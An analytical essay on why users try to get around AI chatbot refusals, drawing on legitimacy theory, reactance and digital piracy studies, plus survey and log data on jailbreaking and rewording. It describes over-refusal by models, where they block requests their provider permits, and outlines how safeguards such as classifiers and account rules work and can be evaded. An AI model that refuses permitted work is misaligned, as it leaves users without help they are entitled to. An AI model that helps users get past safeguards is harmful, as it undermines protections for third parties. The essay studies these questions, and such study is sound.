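# Perceived Legitimacy and the Demand to Circumvent AI Model Restrictions

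## What circumvention and legitimacy mean here

Companies restrict what AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude will do, and the models refuse requests outside those limits. Many users stop when they are refused, but others try to get the answer anyway. One explanation, long familiar from arguments about digital piracy, is that people get around rules they find unfair or misplaced and would respect better ones. Users may also simply want the output badly, find the workaround easy, expect no punishment, or enjoy beating the system. Anyone deciding how to respond needs to know which reasons apply, because making a rule fairer does little to stop users who don't care about fairness.

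Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which one character stabs another, and the chatbot refuses. She can give up and write it herself. She can send the same request again, because a model's answers vary between tries, or reword it, perhaps adding that the scene is for a thriller. She can use a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give what its restrictions forbid. She can also switch to a different model, possibly an unrestricted one that refuses little or nothing, or complain to the company.

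A refusal is a decision by a model, or by a filter attached to it, not to give the user what they asked for. Researchers define it slightly differently. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) counts cases where a system declines in order to maintain safety and ethical standards. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as non-compliant if it does not deliver the requested output, whether or not the model says it is refusing. The second definition fits the novelist's case better. If the chatbot, without objecting, returns a scene in which the two characters talk out their differences, she has not got what she asked for and may well try again.

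Circumvention here means any attempt to get the refused output anyway, including resending or rewording the request, jailbreaking, and switching models. Complaining and giving up don't count. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, because companies sometimes encourage these attempts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, invites users in its help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* to rephrase a flagged question or add context about a legitimate use. The number of reworded requests in a log therefore can't be read as a count of people defying a rule.

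### Where the restriction sits

Some restrictions are in the model itself, which developers train to decline certain requests. The model writes these refusals as ordinary text in its own voice. Separate programs called misuse classifiers often screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Rules attached to the account can also change the outcome, so two people can type the same words into the same product and get different answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, describes trained refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection of abuse and a stricter boundary for accounts that the company rates as higher risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions separate boundaries for users under 18.

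The novelist usually cannot tell which of these stopped her, and the trigger may not have been her prompt. The classifiers on Claude Opus 5 check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns that content the user never typed can trigger them. The wording of a refusal seldom helps her identify the cause. When Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, a safety filter blocked 2% of the requests and returned only an error. In 77% of cases the model replied without complying. Of those replies, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, and 6% pointed to the provider's rules. In *How to turn this off?*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, one participant attributed a block to Claude, while another suspected a network-level check on the model's output.

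Some providers are more open. When Opus 5's safeguards redirect a request to a less capable model, Anthropic shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Without such disclosure, users have to guess who is responsible, and a filter's mistake can feel like a personal judgment. Participants in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, described feeling frustrated, insulted and surveilled when a model misread their intentions. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the model treated it as a request for medical advice.

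### Fear of penalties and felt obligation

Arguments about legitimacy and compliance draw heavily on the work of the social psychologist Tom Tyler. His *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) contrasts two accounts of obedience. On the instrumental account, people respond to incentives and penalties. This is the assumption behind deterrence, which discourages an act through the likelihood and severity of punishment. On the normative account, people act on what they regard as just and moral, and they voluntarily accept an obligation to comply.

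Legitimacy is one normative reason people obey the law, and personal morality is another. Tyler's *Obeying the Law in America* defines legitimacy as the belief that an authority is entitled to be obeyed, while morality concerns whether the law matches a person's own sense of right and wrong. A driver who sees nothing wrong with parking on an empty street may still feel bound by the sign. Among the motives Tyler compared in his 1990 study, morality had the strongest influence on compliance, followed by legitimacy and then the risk of getting caught.

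Researchers measure legitimacy by asking people whether they feel obliged to obey, whether they trust the authorities, and how warmly they feel toward them. Much of the evidence links those answers to people's own reports of their behavior, a weakness Tyler acknowledges in his 2009 lecture *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*. He responds with police records on Australians arrested for drunk driving. Over two years, police rearrested 3.3% of those who rated the law's legitimacy high and 15.6% of those who rated it low. The gap is large, but people who rated it low may also differ in other ways that affect rearrest, such as how much they drink.

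Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, argues that penalties do deter people, but weakly. He concludes from the research that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most, followed by its speed and then its severity. He cites a study of drug laws in which people's risk estimates explained about 5% of the variation in drug use, and another researcher's suggestion that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect. A novelist rewording a prompt is unlikely to estimate her own risk at anywhere near 30%.

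The theory may not apply as well to a chatbot company as it does to police and courts. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 10,487 people who had broken Twitter's rules and followed their accounts for 90 days. Those who felt more fairly treated were less likely to break the rules again, but the association was small (a beta of −0.05). The paper also cautions that the state has an inherent legitimacy that private companies may not be able to replicate, and that fair treatment matters to people partly because it signals membership in a community. A person using a chatbot alone has less of a community to belong to than a Twitter user does.

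### Agreement, fairness and justification

A user who calls a restriction illegitimate may disagree with what it forbids. A novelist, for example, may think models should write violent fiction. Or she may accept the rule but object on grounds of procedural fairness to how the company made or applied it, perhaps because nobody explained it or because the filter misclassified fiction as a threat. Whether the restriction is justified is a separate question, which depends on the reasons for it and not on her opinion of it.

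People judge procedure separately from outcome. Tyler interviewed people in a Chicago traffic court where judges routinely dismissed minor cases. The defendants paid no fine and had no record, but they were angry because they had wanted to present their evidence and get a decision. On Twitter, Katsaros and colleagues found that people's overall sense of fairness tracked their views of the procedure, such as its transparency and the chance to be heard, more closely than their agreement with the decision. According to Tyler, people look for a say in the decision, neutrality, respect, and a sense that the authority has honestly considered their needs. A bare refusal gives the user no say. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, users asked for the chance to clarify what they had meant.

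*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) offers a useful checklist for whether a rule is justified in fact. A rule may fail to deserve compliance because the body behind it lacks authority, its content is indefensible, someone applies a sound rule unfairly, or a particular person has a good enough reason for an exception. The list addresses rules that users ask a model to help them evade, such as a landlord's or a censor's, but it also fits a model's own restrictions. Over-refusal, in which a model refuses something its provider's policy would allow, is a failure of application. Cases are harder when a provider makes a restriction broad on purpose. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes that model's safeguards as "intentionally broad" and advises against using it for professional biology research. A biologist with a harmless question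 may have a strong claim to an exception even if the broad rule is defensible as a policy.

Perceived legitimacy is the user's belief that the rule-maker is entitled to set the rule and that the rule deserves respect. Fair procedure tends to strengthen that belief. Agreeing with the rule's content probably does too, though a user can hold the belief without agreeing with the rule, and vice versa. A user's resentment is poor evidence that a restriction is unjustified.

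### Reactance and neutralization

Reactance is the urge to do something because one has been told not to. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea in 1966. In his theory, as Rosenberg and Siegel summarize it in *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory*, a threat to someone's freedom of behavior motivates the person to restore that freedom.

A good reason for a restriction may not prevent reactance. Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015), in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, asked 57 students to imagine phoning about an apartment. In one version, the landlord refused to rent to a student and hung up. In another, he refused but apologized and explained that earlier student tenants had given him trouble. A control group imagined getting the apartment. On a five-point scale of reactance, the curt refusal scored 3.84, the explained refusal 3.78 and the control 2.19.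 Heart rates rose immediately after the curt refusal, but only after a delay when the landlord explained himself. The study is too small to show that the two refusals were equally provoking, but it suggests that people remain quite irritated even when a refusal is explained.

Neutralization is a justification that lets a person break a rule without feeling guilty. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, were writing about juvenile delinquents, many of whom, they argued, felt guilt and respected honest people. Such a person has not rejected the rule. He has found a reason why it does not bind him this time, and he may well have found it before the act, which is what makes the act possible. They described five of these reasons, and each has an easy equivalent in front of a chatbot:

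- denial of responsibility ("the filter left me no choice")
- denial of injury ("it's only text")
- denial of the victim ("the company deserves it")
- condemnation of the condemners ("they trained it on other people's books")
- appeal to higher loyalties ("my team needs this by Friday")

This makes complaints hard to interpret. A user who calls the filter stupid and hypocritical may be saying why he really circumvented it, or he may be justifying to himself something he was going to do anyway. Both kinds of user would give the same answer in a survey, but a fairer rule would remove only the first kind's motive.

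### A formula for the motives

It helps to write the considerations down side by side. A user tries to circumvent a restriction when

s·b + d − c − pF − m > a

Here b is the value of the blocked output to the user, s is the chance that the attempt succeeds, d is the enjoyment of trying, and c is the effort. The likelihood of a penalty is p, its size is F, and the felt obligation to respect the rule is m. On the other side, a is the value of the best permitted alternative, such as a toned-down scene or an approved route to the full one. The formula is a way to keep track of these factors. Nobody has estimated it, and the units are arbitrary.

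| Safeguard | Term it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Training against jailbreaks; misuse classifiers | lowers s, raises c |
| Charging for blocked requests | raises c |
| Warnings and account suspensions | raise p or F |
| Explaining rules, applying them consistently, hearing appeals | raises m |
| Refusing without a lecture | may lower d by provoking less reactance |
| Verified access, a partial answer, an approved switch to another model | raises a |

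Companies already work on several of these. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a steep fall in s. Anthropic bills for some requests that its classifiers block before any output, including those in biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It also offers verified access to some security professionals and life-science organizations, which raises a only for them. Reducing over-refusal works differently from everything in the table, because when the model answers a request, the user has nothing to circumvent.

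Legitimacy mainly affects m. Tyler's personal morality has no separate variable because someone who thinks an output is wrong will usually not want it, so b is already low. Neutralization lowers m for a single act and can leave the user's general respect for the rule intact.

Some invented numbers show why a drop in circumvention is hard to interpret. Suppose the novelist's scene is worth 10 to her, with a 0.6 chance of success, an effort of 1, an obligation of 1, no enjoyment and no penalty. The left side is then 4, so she tries if a toned-down scene is worth 3. She stops if the company earns enough respect to raise her obligation, m, to 2.5. She also stops if better training cuts her chance of success, s, to 0.4, or if an approved route raises the value of her alternative, a, to 5, but neither change improves her opinion of the rule. A hobbyist who breaks restrictions for fun, with d at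 6 and c at 2, also has a left side of 4, but an approved route wouldn't stop him because he doesn't care about the output.

Rearranging the formula shows that the most effort a user will accept is s·b + d − pF − m − a. Demand to circumvent is the number of users for whom this limit is above zero, together with the size of their limits. A technical barrier that raises the effort c stops attempts but doesn't reduce this demand, so attempts can resume when another easy workaround appears.

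The terms also interact. If there is a threshold near 30%, as a researcher cited by Tyler suggested, multiplying p by F overstates what weak enforcement achieves, because a small risk of a large penalty may have almost no effect. Penalties can also reduce m. Tyler cites research in which sanctions weakened people's own reasons for complying, so that a fine worked like a price. He thinks fair procedure may prevent this, and points to an experiment in which police trained in procedural justice saturated high-crime areas. Crime fell and the legitimacy of the police rose.

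## What piracy research shows about price, convenience, fairness and penalties

Digital piracy is the copying or downloading of films, music, books and software without the copyright holder's permission. People often claim that it depends mainly on price, convenience and fairness, and much less on fear of punishment. Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, made an early version of this claim in 2003, when he said that companies would never stop piracy and had to compete with it.

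Researchers can test explanations for piracy better than most claims about motives, because companies and governments often change one factor at a time. For example, a network pulls its shows from an online store, a tax cut makes e-books cheaper, or a court orders internet providers to block a website. Economists then compare the affected shows or countries with unaffected ones.

Piracy studies don't all measure the same thing. Some count pirated downloads and others count legal sales, and the two need not move together, since a person can start buying albums and keep pirating films. Surveys record what people say they did or intend to do, which may differ from what they actually do. Watson, Zizzo and Fleming (2014), in *Determinants and Welfare Implications of Unlawful File Sharing*, reviewed 206 articles and found that few observed actual behavior. They warn that the studies that did often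 reached different results from the rest.

### Making legal copies available

In 2007 the US television network NBC disagreed with Apple over pricing, and on December 1 its older shows disappeared from the iTunes store. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) tracked downloads of television episodes through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, for two weeks before and after that date. Piracy of NBC's shows rose 11.4% relative to shows from ABC, CBS and Fox, which stayed on iTunes.

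That came to about 48,000 extra pirated downloads a day, although NBC had been selling only about 23,000 episodes a day on iTunes. The paper attributes the gap to obstacles that people face only when they start pirating. Someone who has always bought episodes has to find a pirate site, learn the software and perhaps get over a moral scruple. After that, further downloads are free and take almost no effort, so they download more episodes than they used to buy. If the main deterrent had applied to every download, as a steady fear of punishment would, people who switched should have taken fewer episodes than before. However, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 13,500 to 77,400 downloads a day, so the increase may have been smaller than the lost sales.

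NBC's shows returned to iTunes in September 2008, and piracy of them fell by 7.7% relative to other networks' shows. *Piracy Landscape Study* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2020), a review for the US Patent and Trademark Office, notes that this fall was smaller than the rise when the shows left iTunes, and takes the difference as a sign that pirates are hard to win back. But the fall was not statistically significant in the original study. The return also coincided with the new television season, which made downloads of older episodes swing from day to day. The result is compatible with the idea that starting to pirate takes a one-off effort, but it is weak evidence for it.

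Adding legal copies seems to reduce piracy too. According to the same review, after ABC put its series on Hulu in 2009, piracy of those series fell by 25% relative to shows that had not moved. Hulu was then a free streaming site with a few short advertisements. When 1,520 older films became available to buy or rent on iTunes in 2011 and 2012, piracy of them fell by 12%. The review suggests that Hulu had a larger effect because it was free. Still, no change in availability covered in the review cut piracy by more than a quarter.

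In the most demanding test, some pirates got legal content for free. *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy* (Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith, 2017) reports an experiment run with a telecommunications company on 10,225 households that had used BitTorrent. A randomly chosen half got ten film and television channels free for 45 days and could watch anything from the past week on demand. These households watched 4.6% more television than the others and downloaded 4.2% less data, but they were just as likely to use BitTorrent.

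Techdirt objected in *No Shit* that the gift held only about 12% of what these households wanted, and that virtually nobody had claimed such a service would end piracy. This is a fair complaint about the headline result, but the researchers did look into the mismatch. They estimated each household's tastes from its past downloads and found that the channels carried, on average, 15 of the 150 titles the household would probably like most. According to their model, a household with a perfect match would have been 18% less likely to use BitTorrent. That figure is an extrapolation, since no household had a match above 54% on the 150-title measure.

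The experiment has two other limitations. It provides little evidence about people who pirate only occasionally, because the company identified pirates from logs that mostly catch the heaviest BitTorrent users. Part of the funding also came from a Carnegie Mellon research center that receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, although the researchers state that they worked without outside oversight.

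### Lowering the price and removing locks

Ireland cut its sales tax on e-books in January 2019, and Irish stores passed the saving on, so prices fell by about 14%. *Price, Piracy, and Search* compares visits to e-book piracy sites from Ireland with visits from European countries that had not changed their tax. Total visits fell only slightly, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

The firm that supplied the data divides the total into direct visits, where someone types in a pirate site's address, and indirect visits, where someone arrives through a search engine or a link. Direct visits did not change, but indirect visits fell by 27% over the period, and by 35 to 45% in its final months.

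The paper offers two explanations. First, people who know the address have already learned how to pirate and have little reason to look at a bookshop's prices. Second, people who search are still spending effort and may come across the lower price among the results. The second explanation would also account for the effect's growth, as more searchers would notice the new price over time. A visit does not always lead to a download, and typing in an address is only a rough sign of experience. Even so, the result is consistent with the free-television experiment, in which heavy BitTorrent users watched the free channels but were no less likely to keep using BitTorrent.

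It may also explain why earlier research on price was inconclusive. Watson and colleagues found that high prices appeared to reduce sales but found no clear evidence that price affected file sharing. Researchers who looked only at total visits in Ireland would have reached the same conclusion and missed the people who did respond.

Usability's effect on piracy is harder to judge because the main evidence concerns sales. Songs from iTunes once came with copy protection, which limited the devices that could play them. Record labels dropped it at different times, so an economist could compare their sales before and after. According to Danaher and colleagues' review, removing the protection raised legal sales on iTunes by 10%, mostly through less popular albums. Some of those buyers may have previously pirated music. But the reviewers suggest that customers also shared and discovered more music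 once they could move files freely, which could raise sales without reducing piracy.

Delays have a similar effect. The review cites an unpublished paper in which a film's foreign box-office revenue fell by at least 1.3% for each week its foreign release lagged behind the American one. The researchers linked this loss to piracy by comparing genres that people pirate more with those they pirate less.

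### Does unfairness cause piracy?

People who feel overcharged pirate more. *Price, Piracy, and Search* cites work by Kukla-Gryz and colleagues, who surveyed customers of Poland's largest online e-book store in 2015 and received 1,055 complete answers. They asked customers what they had paid for their last fiction book, what price would have been fair, and whether they had recently acquired an e-book or audiobook from an unauthorized source. About 24% said they had. The more the actual price exceeded the fair one, the more likely customers were to admit to piracy. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the fair price with the most customers would pay, or with what they would pay if they could choose the price.

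The Polish researchers found an association and do not claim to have found a cause, which could run either way. Someone who regularly gets books for free may come to regard any price as too high. Lack of money could produce both the complaint and the piracy. The complaint may also be a neutralization, in Sykes and Matza's sense, that makes the download easier to justify. Two researchers cited in the Irish price study suggested this, saying that pirates tell themselves they wouldn't have to do it if the legal price were lower. The Polish researchers also tested whether the link between unfairness and piracy was stronger among people with particular moral views, as their theories predicted, and found no significant difference.

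The Irish price cut doesn't show whether perceived fairness affects piracy either, because a lower price saves money as well as seeming fairer. A proper test would change how fair a price seems without changing the price, for instance by showing some customers how much of it goes to the author. None of the studies here did that, so fairness has the weakest support of the three motives in the popular claim.

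A related motive has somewhat more support. Kos Koklič and Kukar-Kinney (2026), in *Digital piracy through the lens of moral intensity and risk perception*, report surveys of 625 American and 514 Slovenian adults. About 25% of the Americans and 63% of the Slovenians said they had illegally downloaded files. Respondents rated how much harm illegal downloading does to society and how strongly society disapproves of it. On a five-point scale, American pirates averaged 3.01 and non-pirates 3.93, and the gap in Slovenia was similar. Pirates with higher scores downloaded fewer files, though this result was clear in Slovenia and less certain in the US.

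This fits Tyler's finding that personal morality influences compliance more than legitimacy or fear does. But people who downloaded more also made more excuses for it, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether low concern led to the downloading or resulted from it.

### Penalties and blocking

France's HADOPI law let copyright holders monitor internet traffic for piracy and target the people they caught with warnings, then penalties. French digital music sales rose by 22 to 25% relative to sales in other countries, with larger increases in the most pirated genres. The rise began before the law took effect, when the debate in parliament drew heavy publicity. People seem to have reacted to the expectation of punishment, but the debate may also have persuaded some of them that piracy was wrong, and these effects can't be separated using sales figures.

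Smith and Telang's *Why Digital Media Require a Strategic Rethink* cites the French agency's report that music piracy fell by 17% or more. That figure deserves more caution than the sales figures because the agency was assessing its own program. Smith and Telang conclude from the episode that people pirate because it is easy and safe.

Such an effect can fade quickly, as it did in Sweden. The country's IPRED law made it easier for copyright holders to pursue pirates in court, and music sales rose by 36% over the next six months. Sales returned to their old level once Swedes saw that enforcement was lax. This fits Tyler's argument that the perceived certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

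Another study of similar warning-and-penalty laws in six countries found no increase in cinema revenue. Danaher and colleagues suggest that piracy was doing cinemas little harm, so there were few lost sales to recover. This is plausible because a downloaded film is a poor substitute for going to the cinema. But the result would be the same if the laws had failed to deter anyone.

Blocking a website makes piracy more work without threatening anyone. In May 2012 British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, a leading source of pirated files, and its users moved to other pirate sites rather than legal ones. In November 2013 the providers blocked 19 video sites at once, and people who had used those sites made 8% more visits to paid streaming services. When courts ordered blocks on 53 more sites, the increase was 7 to 12%, and some users took out new subscriptions. These results fit poorly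 with the popular claim, because paid use rose when pirate sites became harder to replace, even though the legal services had become neither cheaper nor fairer.

*Why do people file share unlawfully?* (Fleming, Watson and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey that fits the first British result. After a block on The Pirate Bay, 72% of participants reported no change in their unlawful file sharing, 21% reported less and 5% reported more.

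The table below shows changes in piracy separately from changes in legal sales or use. A dash means the studies described here give no figure.

| Change | Piracy | Legal sales or use |
|---|---|---|
| NBC leaves iTunes | Up 11.4% | DVD sales unchanged |
| ABC joins Hulu | Down 25% | – |
| 1,520 films join iTunes | Down 12% | – |
| Free channels for 45 days | BitTorrent use as likely as before | Television viewing up 4.6% |
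| Irish e-book prices fall 14% | No clear change in total; indirect visits down 27% | – |
| iTunes drops copy protection | – | Music sales up 10% |
| HADOPI in France | Down 17% or more, by the agency's count | Digital music sales up 22–25% |
| IPRED in Sweden | – | Music sales up 36%, then back to normal |
| Penalty laws in six countries | – | Cinema revenue unchanged |
| Britain blocks one site | Users move to other pirate sites | No increase |
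| Britain blocks 19 sites, then 53 more | – | Paid streaming visits up 8%, then 7–12% |

Most of the evidence on availability and price is about how much people pirate, while most of the evidence on penalties and blocking is about how much they buy, so it is hard to say which approach works better. The 25% fall in piracy of ABC's shows and the 25% rise in French music sales could represent very different changes in behavior. If people in a country buy 100 songs a day and pirate 1,000, replacing 25 of the pirated songs with purchases would raise sales by 25% but reduce piracy by only 2.5%.

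### Why surveys give a different picture of fear

Surveys tend to find that fear of the law matters little. Fleming and colleagues cite a study in which the perceived benefits of file sharing predicted how much of it people reported doing, but the perceived legal risk did not. Their own analysis of 33 studies, with 13,267 participants in total, found that people's intentions to pirate correlated with their attitude toward piracy, the approval of people around them, and their confidence that they could do it.

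These findings don't necessarily contradict the French and Swedish ones, because legal risk may usually have little effect on piracy even if a believable threat can change behavior. If nearly everyone thinks the risk is tiny, differences in perceived risk can't explain much about who pirates. A well-publicized new law can change a whole country's beliefs about the risk at once, but a survey taken in a quiet year wouldn't show that effect.

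In both the American and Slovenian surveys, pirates thought piracy less risky than non-pirates did. Among people who had already pirated, however, perceived risk had no significant relation to how many files they downloaded. Perceived risk may deter people from starting, then stop deterring them once they have pirated without trouble. The questions were mostly about faulty files and damaged computers, though, so the answers are only a loose guide to fear of the law.

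*Explaining Digital Piracy* (Eisend, 2019) pooled far more evidence, with 1,373 results from 174 studies in 36 countries. Its combined model explains 42 to 53% of the variation in people's attitudes, intentions and behavior. The strongest explanation was reinforcement, roughly that people repeat what has rewarded them before. Eisend therefore recommends breaking habits by making pirate sites harder to reach. He also thinks describing the risks of piracy is more promising than asking people to support the industry.

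Eisend also advises against making more legal copies available, even though he favors legal products that are good and easy to use. That advice is hard to reconcile with the falls in piracy after ABC joined Hulu and the 1,520 films were added to iTunes. Those two studies are the better guide on this point because they measured piracy before and after a real change, whereas Eisend's analysis mixes attitudes and intentions with behavior.

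### Threatening messages can backfire

Anti-piracy warnings may provoke the people they are meant to deter. Kate Whitman, Zahra Murad and Joe Cox tested three anti-piracy messages on 962 adults in the UK. Two threatened legal or security trouble, and the third was educational. According to ScienceAlert, the most threatening message raised men's intentions to pirate by 18% and lowered women's by 52%. The educational message had no noticeable effect.

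Whitman attributes the increase to reactance. The researchers' university, the University of Portsmouth, adds in *Digital piracy research reveals surprising gender differences* that the threats raised intentions most among people who already viewed piracy favorably. Whitman and Cox note in *The rising tide of piracy* that men tend to pirate more than women, so the threats discouraged women but provoked the group that pirates more.

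The university's summary also overstates the result by saying that men increased their piracy behavior. Participants only reported what they intended to do, as PsyPost notes, and nobody checked what they downloaded afterwards. An earlier study, *Peer-to-peer file-sharing* (2010), looked at both intentions and behavior and did not find that reactance predicted either. It is quite possible that a threatening message annoys people into saying they will pirate more, but that most of them don't then change what they do.

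A threatening message is also different from a new threat. The French had reason to think their risk had gone up, because parliament was debating a law that would raise it. Someone who reads a stern warning in a survey has to put up with its tone but learns almost nothing new about the chance of a penalty.

### Casual and practised pirates

Convenient and cheap legal copies reduce piracy, but so can broad blocking, and credible penalties can at least raise legal sales. The popular claim is therefore about half right. It also treats pirates as one group, but casual and practised pirates seem to respond quite differently.

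A casual pirate has to search for a site each time, wonder whether the file contains a virus, and perhaps feel a little guilty. A cheaper e-book can be enough to change her mind, and so can a block that covers most of the sites she would have found. A practised pirate already has the address and the software, so piracy is less trouble for him. Godinho de Matos and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model, in which a viewer compares the price of buying a film, the poor fit of a subscription catalog and the trouble of piracy, and picks the option with the smallest drawback. If piracy is no trouble at all, the viewer will choose it over even a free subscription that lacks the film he wants.

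The formula from the previous section gives the same answer. For a practised pirate, the chance of success, s, is close to 1, while the effort c, the expected penalty pF and the felt obligation m are close to 0. If he gets no enjoyment from pirating, he will stop only when the legal alternative, a, is worth as much to him as the pirated copy, b. For a casual pirate, c, pF and m already offset much of b, so a modest improvement in a can be enough to make him stop.

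This also suggests that when a company removes a legal option, even temporarily, it may push casual users into learning to pirate, a skill they keep after the option returns. The NBC case is the best example, although its evidence on what happened after the option returned is statistically weak. No study here followed the same people from their first pirated file onward. Researchers inferred experience from an address typed into a browser, an appearance in BitTorrent logs, or a yes in a survey, so the two groups are less distinct than the results make them look.

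### How AI refusals differ from piracy

Learning to get around restrictions is probably a one-off effort with AI too, so a user who has got around one refusal will find the next one easier. People restricted on one model may also switch to another, much as people moved to other pirate sites after the first British block. The comparison fails in several other respects.

The most obvious difference from piracy is that a refused output often has no legal version at any price. A viewer who can't find a show on iTunes may be able to buy the DVD. If a chatbot refuses to write a novelist's stabbing scene, she can't pay extra for it, and if every mainstream model refuses, there is no store where she can buy it. Providers can sometimes create a permitted way to get the output, but they have to decide who qualifies and how much to allow, whereas film companies mostly just have to put the film on sale.

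Money also plays a smaller part in circumventing AI restrictions than in piracy. People pirate partly to avoid paying, so a price cut addresses at least one of their reasons. A person who rewords a refused prompt may already be a paying subscriber, and a cheaper subscription would not remove the refusal.

Mistaken refusals are also more common with AI models than with films. Over-refusal is roughly like a store refusing to sell someone a film because it misunderstood what she wanted it for, which rarely happens. Some AI users are therefore trying to get something the provider meant them to have, which is seldom true of pirates. Piracy also infringes copyright, while rewording a prompt is often ordinary use of the product, and Anthropic invites users to do it.

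A first attempt at jailbreaking is much easier than learning BitTorrent was, because rewording a prompt takes seconds and needs no special software. But a jailbreak may stop working when the provider retrains the model, while a pirated film keeps working. The provider can also see jailbreak attempts on its own service, whereas a film studio usually can't see people pirating its films. The provider loses this advantage when a user switches to an unrestricted model on her own computer.

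Finally, some AI restrictions protect third parties from grave harm, whereas copyright mainly protects the income of the people who make and sell the work. A studio that cuts piracy by a quarter has done well. If an AI company cuts the number of people who get usable help with a biological weapon by a quarter, the rest could still kill a great many people. For such restrictions, the average user's response matters much less than whether a few determined people succeed, and better offers have the least effect on practised circumventers.

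## How many users try to get round refusals, and what sets them off

Most people who have had a chatbot refuse a request say they have tried at least once to get around the refusal. But in logs of real conversations, users usually send nothing more in a conversation after a model refuses their opening request. Part of the difference arises because the first finding counts people and the second counts refusals. The rest depends on where users go after a refusal.

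### What British users report

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024. The sample closely matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. Grosse and Ebert then surveyed these regular users and kept 906 sets of answers, nearly all from people who used ChatGPT.

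The researchers asked people whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to answer them or do a task. Of the 834 people whose answers the paper reports, 351 (42%) said yes, and just over half of those remembered only one refusal. The researchers then asked the people who said yes whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something it had refused at first. The question covered resending and rewording as well as jailbreaks, but not switching to another model. In total, 231 people had tried, about half of them more than once.

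Just over a quarter of regular users, or roughly one British adult in ten, had tried to get round a refusal. The paper gives the share as a fourth, 27%, 28% and "nearly a third" in different places, partly because some figures are based on all 906 people and others on only 834. About two thirds of the people who had met a refusal (231 of 351) had tried to get round one, which is a more useful rate for understanding reactions to refusals.

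Refusals may not have caused two thirds of these people to attempt circumvention. Someone who enjoys probing a chatbot will run into more refusals than someone who uses it for recipes, so a taste for testing limits could produce both the refusals and the attempts. The rate also leaves out anyone who had used a jailbreak from the start and never seen a refusal, because only people who answered yes to the first question were asked the second.

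Three motives were about equally common among the 231. Of these people, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities and boundaries, 121 wanted fun or entertainment, and 120 wanted the information. They could pick more than one motive, and 103 did. Nearly half, 111 people, did not say they wanted the information.

In the formula from the first section, boundary-testing mostly belongs under d, the enjoyment of trying, and seeking information under b, the value of the output. Entertainment could belong under either, since one person may want a rude limerick and another may want to beat the filter. Still, the answers suggest that d matters a good deal for ordinary users, and a fairer rule would do little to reduce it. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better name for most of this than jailbreaking.

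Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether people thought the refusal was fair. They first listed two motives and added boundary-testing after pilot volunteers suggested it, but nobody seems to have suggested an option for a mistaken or unreasonable refusal. Two people wrote in their own reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other was sure that the chatbot had misread the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". Some people in *Beyond the Single Turn* similarly felt that a model had mistaken them for a risk.

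One such reply out of 231 doesn't show that the complaint is rare, because people seldom write in a reason when a listed one roughly fits. Someone who ticked the box for information may also have found the refusal absurd. The survey therefore gives a good idea of how many people try to get round refusals and a rougher idea of what they want, but it doesn't measure how many thought they were justified.

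Women made up 26% of those who had tried to get round a refusal, although they were 42% of the whole sample. People who rated themselves as skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried. But in a statistical model that included gender, self-rated skill, age and other traits, none of them reliably predicted who had tried.

More people use chatbots now than in 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use them, roughly a quarter of US adults daily. The newcomers may experiment less than the early enthusiasts did, which would lower the British rate, or they may ask more personal and sensitive questions, which would raise it.

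Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 people for *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, and 66.3% said they had been refused a request they considered legitimate. The sample is small, and the figure does not show whether these people tried harder to get round refusals than people who thought their refusals were justified.

### Measuring the effect of a refusal

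Logs record what people did, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memories. Researchers often use two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where visitors tried various models between April and August 2023. WildChat comes from a site that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to let researchers publish their conversations.

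Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that refusals made up about 2.5% of sampled replies in the first collection and under 1% in the second. Refusals were about as common among replies that drew negative feedback, such as a correction or a reworded request, as among replies picked at random. Most people who reword a prompt are unhappy with an answer, which is another reason not to count reworded prompts as circumvention. An analyst has to work out what users would have done if the model had not refused.

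Models refuse riskier requests more often, and people who send those tend to leave sooner whatever the reply, so simply comparing refused requests with answered ones overstates how much refusals make users leave. For one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but adjusting for differences in the requests shrank the gap to 3 points.

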